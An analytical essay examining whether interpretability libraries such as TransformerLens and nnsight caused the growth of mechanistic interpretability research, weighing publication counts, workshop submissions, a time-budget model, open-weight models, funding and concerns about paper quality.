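Bibliographic databases give the smallest figures. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They warn that such databases leave out blogs and forums, where much of the research appears, and that many people who do this kind of work don't use the term. The term has also spread to older methods such as probing, so part of the increase is relabelling. The counts are also unreliable, since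 the yearly figures add up to 35 but a search for the same phrase returned only 24 papers in total.

Workshop submissions show faster and more recent growth. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions for its first edition at ICML 2024, 320 for NeurIPS 2025 and 801 for ICML 2026. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, reports that more than 600 people attended the second. The submission counts include rejected papers and work from the large laboratories, and they start too late to show what happened when TransformerLens came out. The announcement of the first edition, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, calls the event a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy.

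Applications to training programmes would be better evidence about newcomers, but the available figures don't show how applications changed over time. Although ARENA turned away most applicants to its fourth run, one run isn't enough to show how fast demand was growing.

Figures on the use of the libraries need even more caution. The count of over 500 public repositories that rely on TransformerLens comes from a 2025 Manifund comment recommending a donation to the project. Such a count can include coursework and abandoned experiments, but misses private code and notebooks that install the library without declaring it as a dependency. The TransformerLens project page also shows total downloads, but a new Colab session usually has to install the package again, so one student can add dozens of downloads.

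AI research as a whole grew over the same years. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 8,733 main papers at five large AI conferences in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. The number with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 to 3,720. Interpretability could therefore have grown about tenfold in three years just by keeping its share of language-model research.

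### How much of it was independent

There is no separate count of independent interpretability work. The closest figures come from a language model that classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by its title and abstract. It labelled 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety research, 101 from 2023, 370 from 2024 and 744 from 2025. Interpretability was the largest of 17 subfields, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026.

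In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to at least one organisation on a list of AI companies, safety groups, training programmes and funders. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. They were probably mostly university researchers, who count as independent here but aren't the self-taught newcomers with a Colab notebook whom Nanda hoped to help. Newcomers often publish on blogs or at workshops, which these conference figures leave out.

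It also matters whether growth comes from more people or from more papers per person. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) separates the two for computer science as a whole between 2010 and 2025. It divides each paper equally among its authors, so that

$$\text{papers} = \text{authors} \times \text{average papers per author}$$

and attributes nearly all the growth to the number of authors. A library could increase either factor, by speeding up existing researchers or by letting in people who would otherwise have given up. But if interpretability grew mainly because more people took it up, it only did what computer science did in general, so that pattern wouldn't be evidence for the libraries.

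### Sixty hours with and without a library

The case for the libraries is that they save time, and a small model shows what this could do. Suppose a researcher has $T$ hours, needs $S$ hours to get the first experiment working and then $c$ hours for each experiment. The number of experiments is

$$n = \frac{T - S}{c}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a student has 60 hours to spare. Writing hooks by hand might take 40 hours of set-up and 4 hours per experiment, which leaves time for 5 experiments. If a library cuts the set-up to 4 hours and each experiment to 1 hour, the same student can run 56.

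The two savings multiply. Cutting only the set-up would allow 14 experiments, and cutting only the time per experiment would allow 20. How much a researcher gains also depends on how much time they have:

| Hours available | Experiments, hand-written hooks | Experiments, library | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 36 | – |
| 60 | 5 | 56 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 40 | 196 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 490 | 1,996 | 4.1 |

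Set-up takes up little of the year for someone who works on interpretability full-time, so the ratio approaches 4, the factor by which the library cuts the time for each experiment. Someone with only 40 hours can run experiments with the library but would not have time to run any without it.

If the libraries drove the growth, it should be largest among people with little time, such as students, trainees and hobbyists. It should also concentrate on models the libraries support and methods they make easy, because a researcher who needs an unsupported model or a new kind of intervention still has to do much of the old set-up work.

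The model overstates the libraries' effect, though, because it leaves out the time a beginner needs to learn the subject. Nanda's estimates for that preparation, which includes the TransformerLens exercises, add up to between 35 and 100 hours. The student would therefore have at most 25 of the 60 hours left for research, and possibly none.

If choosing an experiment and interpreting the result takes another 3 hours, the student can complete 2 experiments with hand-written hooks and 14 with the library. Suppose a paper needs 20 experiments and 200 hours of reading, planning and writing. It would take 320 hours with hooks and 224 with the library, so an experienced researcher would produce about 1.4 times as many papers with the library. That is far less than the growth in any of the counts above. If the libraries explain much of that growth, they must have done it mainly by bringing in people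 who would not otherwise have started.

### Nobody seems to have timed researchers

Measuring how many hours researchers save with these libraries would settle much of this, but no such measurement seems to have been published. The developers of Garcon, nnsight, TransformerLens and MURANO have instead offered a mix of impressions, machine speeds and statement counts. A script with half as many statements may take a tenth of the time to write if the removed statements are the ones where people get stuck, or nearly the same time if most of the work is choosing the prompts.

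The most systematic user study so far measured satisfaction. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, set up a European counterpart to NDIF at a German university of applied sciences, with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. Sixteen researchers in seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used the service through nnsight for about six weeks in May and June 2025. On average, they rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for how easy it was to learn and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. Many preferred nnsight to TransformerLens, mainly because it could run experiments remotely and fitted into ordinary PyTorch code.

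The organisers had selected participants with expertise and a stated need for heavy computation, so it isn't surprising that these users valued remote GPUs. The pilot had no comparison group and no record of how long tasks took without the service. Requests climbed to more than 700 on one day in late June, possibly because users had become fluent or because the pilot was about to end.

A course could easily run the missing experiment by assigning all its participants the same patching task, having a random half write PyTorch hooks and the other half use a library, and recording the hours and errors. If the task really took about 40 hours with hooks and 4 with a library, a class of 30 would be enough to show the difference.

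### Other reasons people came to the field

Newcomers need to believe that a research topic might lead somewhere, and in 2020 there was little reason to believe this about the internals of language models. By the end of 2022, Anthropic had described induction heads and used toy models to show how superposition works, and the Redwood team had explained a whole circuit in GPT-2 small. In 2023, sparse autoencoders began to extract readable features from language models. These findings gave other people questions to follow up and methods to copy. Some of the methods needed no special library. For example, a student can train a toy model of superposition in plain PyTorch.

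The release of open-weight models is an even stronger explanation for the growth, since outsiders can't study a model's activations without its weights, whereas they can write their own hooks if they have no library. EleutherAI's Pythia models, published in 2023, came in a range of sizes with saved copies from throughout training, so outsiders could study how a mechanism formed as well as how it worked in the final model. Meta's Llama models, first released the same year, were closer to the systems that the public was using.

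ChatGPT made far more people want to know how language models work. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, attribute the increase in interpretability research to the development and widespread use of powerful language models. There was commercial demand too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI's opacity keeps it out of many high-stakes financial uses and is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if that obstacle disappeared, but many of its customers would benefit too.

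Finally, funders paid people to do the work and experienced researchers advised them. MATS offered a ten-week research phase in Berkeley in summer 2024, with interpretability among its subjects. Ten full-time weeks come to 400 hours. In the time-budget model, that makes funding alone more valuable than a library alone:

| | 60 spare hours | Ten funded weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written hooks | 5 | 90 |
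| Library | 56 | 396 |

A mentor adds something that the table leaves out, by steering a trainee away from experiments that aren't worth running.

The same table shows why neither the library nor the funding has a fixed share of the growth. Together they raise the number of experiments from 5 to 396, an increase of 391. The library adds 51 of these (13 per cent) if it comes first, but 306 (78 per cent) if the funding comes first. Both figures are correct, because each cause makes the other more effective. It is more useful to ask how many experiments would have been run if one of the two had been missing.

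### What happened first

Several of the ideas that shaped the field came before TransformerLens was easy to obtain. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability, seven of them from 2020 to 2022. The forum posts in GreaterWrong's *Interpretability ML and AI* include an analysis of grokking from 15 August 2022 and an interim report on sparse autoencoders from 13 December 2022. The first version named TransformerLens was released on PyPI twelve days later.

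Research groups could already use the library under the name EasyTransformer, as the work on the names circuit shows, so the release date doesn't cleanly separate research done with the library from research done without it. Still, the library can't have supplied ideas that were older than it was, though it could have helped other people follow them up. Connor Kissane, for example, used it to reproduce part of Anthropic's work on how induction heads form, which would have taken longer without it.

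Dumas says that early work used hand-written hooks and that specialised libraries followed "as the field matured". On this account, growth created the demand for tools. SAELens fits that account, because interest in sparse autoencoders preceded the library. Influence probably ran in both directions, but a graph of papers and downloads rising together can't show which came first.

The dates don't show how much of the surge that began in 2023 was due to the libraries. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four weeks before TransformerLens 0.2.0, and Llama and Pythia followed within months. Conference papers then took about a year to appear in large numbers, and by then anybody entering the field had access to all four.

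In the latest surge, submissions to the workshop rose from 320 to 801 in the seven months between its second and third editions. TransformerLens 3 came out in April 2026, only about three months before the third edition. Coding agents had suddenly become easier to use, while the older tools had not. Single-author papers rose from 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24 per cent in 2026 (about 200), and made up more than a quarter of the total increase over that period. The proportion of submissions whose first author was also the first author of another submission rose from 6 to 19 per cent.

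The time-budget model predicts more solo work when experiments take less time. But writing a paper also became faster over the same period, and the single-author papers contained more AI-written text than average. The growth in these papers is therefore better evidence of the effect of coding and writing assistants than of hook points.

### Library users and everyone else

A more direct test would be to check the code of a sample of independent papers and count how many used an interpretability library. If only a small share did, the libraries could not explain much of the growth. Nobody has published such a count. The figure of 500 repositories comes without a total to compare it with, and the project's gallery of research shows only selected successes. *NNsight and NDIF* mentions studies from 2023 and 2024 whose researchers still built their own hooks for each experiment, so the libraries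 had not replaced that approach even in published work.

If a large share of researchers used the libraries, it would be harder to tell how much of the growth the libraries caused. Someone who used TransformerLens might have done the same work without it by spending another week writing hooks. The first independent results described earlier differ in how much they needed a library. The docstring study relied on a great deal of patching, which a library makes much easier, while the Othello-GPT result depended on a better choice of labels.

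Beginners are more likely to have needed the library, since they are the most likely to abandon a project over a confusing tuple or a wrong module name. Abandoned projects leave no record, so a survey of people who considered interpretability research but didn't pursue it would help, particularly if it asked what stopped them.

### Models before and after a library supports them

The libraries should also have affected which models people studied. If engineering holds researchers back, the number of papers about a model should grow faster after TransformerLens adds it than the number about similar models that the library still can't load.

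Past additions are a poor test of whether library support leads to more research, because maintainers and contributors usually add models that people already want to study. A rise in papers afterwards might have happened anyway. TransformerLens 3 allows a better test because its new adapters added thousands of models at once, whether or not anybody had asked for them, to the roughly 200 that version 2 supported. Researchers could compare the number of papers on these models before and after April 2026, but six months is too short for most papers to appear.

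The best evidence so far is that the 184 papers surveyed by the nnsight team concentrate on small models. This fits the prediction, because TransformerLens supported GPT-2 and other small models from the start, but the other advantages of small models described earlier explain it equally well.

Activation patching and the logit lens were among the features that participants in the European pilot used most, even though they were working in nnsight, where users write such experiments themselves. TransformerLens has ready-made functions for patching. If the same techniques are popular in both libraries, researchers probably choose them mainly because they are standard in the literature, and only a little because of built-in functions.

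### Growth in neighbouring fields

Other areas of AI research show how much growth can happen without libraries for reading transformer activations. Web of Science publications on explainable AI, the wider field that includes methods for justifying a model's individual decisions, rose from 934 in 2022 to 1,963 in 2024, while those on mechanistic interpretability rose from 3 to 23. Mechanistic interpretability grew nearly eightfold and explainable AI about twofold, but a large multiple is easier to reach when starting from three publications.

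Explainable AI isn't a true comparison group because it had its own toolkits. Research on interpretable machine learning had also grown greatly before the current libraries could have contributed much. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024, and growth in the wider literature accelerated after 2018.

Other kinds of AI safety research make a closer comparison, because they drew on similar people, funders and public concern. Researchers can search for prompts that make a model misbehave without access to its activations, yet the classification of conference papers found 286 papers on this kind of red-teaming, along with 457 on training models to behave as intended. Safety research as a whole grew more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, so interpretability would surely have grown a great deal even if researchers had still been writing hooks by hand.

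Without the libraries, interpretability might not have grown as much relative to the rest of safety research. It overtook adversarial robustness as the largest area of the field in 2023, just after TransformerLens appeared and while ARENA was writing exercises that used it. The timing is weak evidence that the libraries contributed, but the findings of 2022 could have produced the same change on their own.

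The conference data also suggest that money and mentoring explain only part of the growth. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers, about 600 had a verified link to a listed organisation or funder. MATS was the leading organisation behind 48 papers, and 120 credited Open Philanthropy. Even allowing for missed links, well over half the papers came from people with no direct connection to these institutions. But some of those people had probably learned from free course material that the same funders had paid for, and the data don't include trainees' blog posts.

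### What users and developers say

The people who know the libraries best believe they made a large difference. In his Manifund comment, Nanda wrote that open-source tools greatly speed up research outside big organisations. McDougall said that TransformerLens had been invaluable to him and many people he knew.

Nanda and McDougall both had good opportunities to see this, but both also had a stake in the library, since Nanda created it and McDougall wrote exercises built around it. MATS's *AI Interpretability* lists Nanda as a mentor, so people who used his library may also have been following his research advice or hoping to work with him. This makes it difficult to separate the influence of his software on beginners from that of his reputation.

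On the TransformerLens project page, Nanda gives a different reason for the field's unsolved problems. He writes that the usual answer to why nobody has done something yet is "just that there aren't enough people". He adds that the bar for entry is low, which is partly due to the library. But if the main shortage was of people, anything that attracted them, including ChatGPT and a few striking papers, could have had as much effect as a faster way to attach hooks.

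Reviewers from outside the project don't add much independent evidence. Sawant and Krejčí call TransformerLens a "key practical tool" that is especially useful for testing hypotheses quickly. Their account of why it exists closely follows Nanda's note on the project page, and they didn't measure its effect. They also say it reduces the need for large-scale computing, but they seem to confuse the software with the models people study with it. Patching a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much GPU memory with TransformerLens as without it.

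In 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who had no library to promote, thought that mechanistic interpretability still attracted limited interest compared with the rest of explainable AI because it takes a lot of expertise and effort. TransformerLens had been available for more than two years by then. Either it had lowered the barrier less than its supporters believe, or most of the difficulty lies outside the code.

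### Whether more papers meant more knowledge

Some of the added work is clearly poor. Before reviewing began for the 2026 workshop, its organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. They had also read hundreds of abstracts in their own field, and often could not tell what a paper was claiming after three attempts. An AI-text detector flagged the most text among the rejected papers and the least among the best ones. It flagged less than a quarter of the text in more than 90 per cent of the papers chosen as highlights.

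The detector measures only style, so it can flag a careful researcher who used AI to improve awkward English and miss nonsense that a person wrote without help. Another venue, NeurIPS (2026), was stricter. It required papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written, on the grounds that AI-generated text is often slick but can stray far from what the authors meant.

Peer review may also be getting worse at removing weak papers. By 2026, the detector flagged at least one passage in half the reviews for the interpretability workshop, and the full text of 17 per cent. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both an AI-written review and a human one, the AI-written review's score was 1.38 points higher on average.

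Unless the workshop's standard fell steeply, the amount of competent research also grew, though more slowly than the number of submissions. The workshop had room for about 200 posters in 2026, and so many papers met its standard that the organisers added a category for online posters. More papers passed review that year than the 143 submitted in 2024.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that most research addresses fragments of the goal, such as locating a feature or finding one circuit, and that these fragments fall short of a complete explanation of how models work. Their list of milestones stops in 2023, although their own search found nearly twice as many publications from 2024 as from the previous two years combined. This is partly because people need a few years to recognise which results mattered.

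They also describe an older complaint from researchers in natural language processing, who accused the newer community of rediscovering their methods. A library can make this worse if it gives beginners a technique without its history. For instance, TransformerLens provides activation patching as a ready-made function, which users can run without knowing what Vig's team had done with the technique in 2020.

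Review articles can't establish how much of the literature is sound. Sawant and Krejčí followed a standard procedure for mapping a field and, as it allows, didn't formally assess the quality of the studies they included. Citation counts wouldn't help much either, since a flawed circuit can become a popular test case. A more informative test would be to rerun a random sample of published experiments and see how many of the claims hold on new prompts or other models. The libraries make such checks easy to run, at least for small models.

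Some of the most useful recent work has lowered confidence in earlier results. Google DeepMind did this for sparse autoencoders, a method many people had spent a year or more on, by comparing them with simple probes. Haklay's team found reason to doubt a published label for one attention head. Such results save other people from building on mistakes, even though they don't make the field look more successful.

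Researchers also disagree about what would count as progress. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Broadly, pragmatists want methods that help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, while ambitious researchers hope to explain a model's computation in full. A circuit for one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small contributes little to such tasks, but someone pursuing a full explanation would consider it a small advance if the methods that found it also work on larger models.
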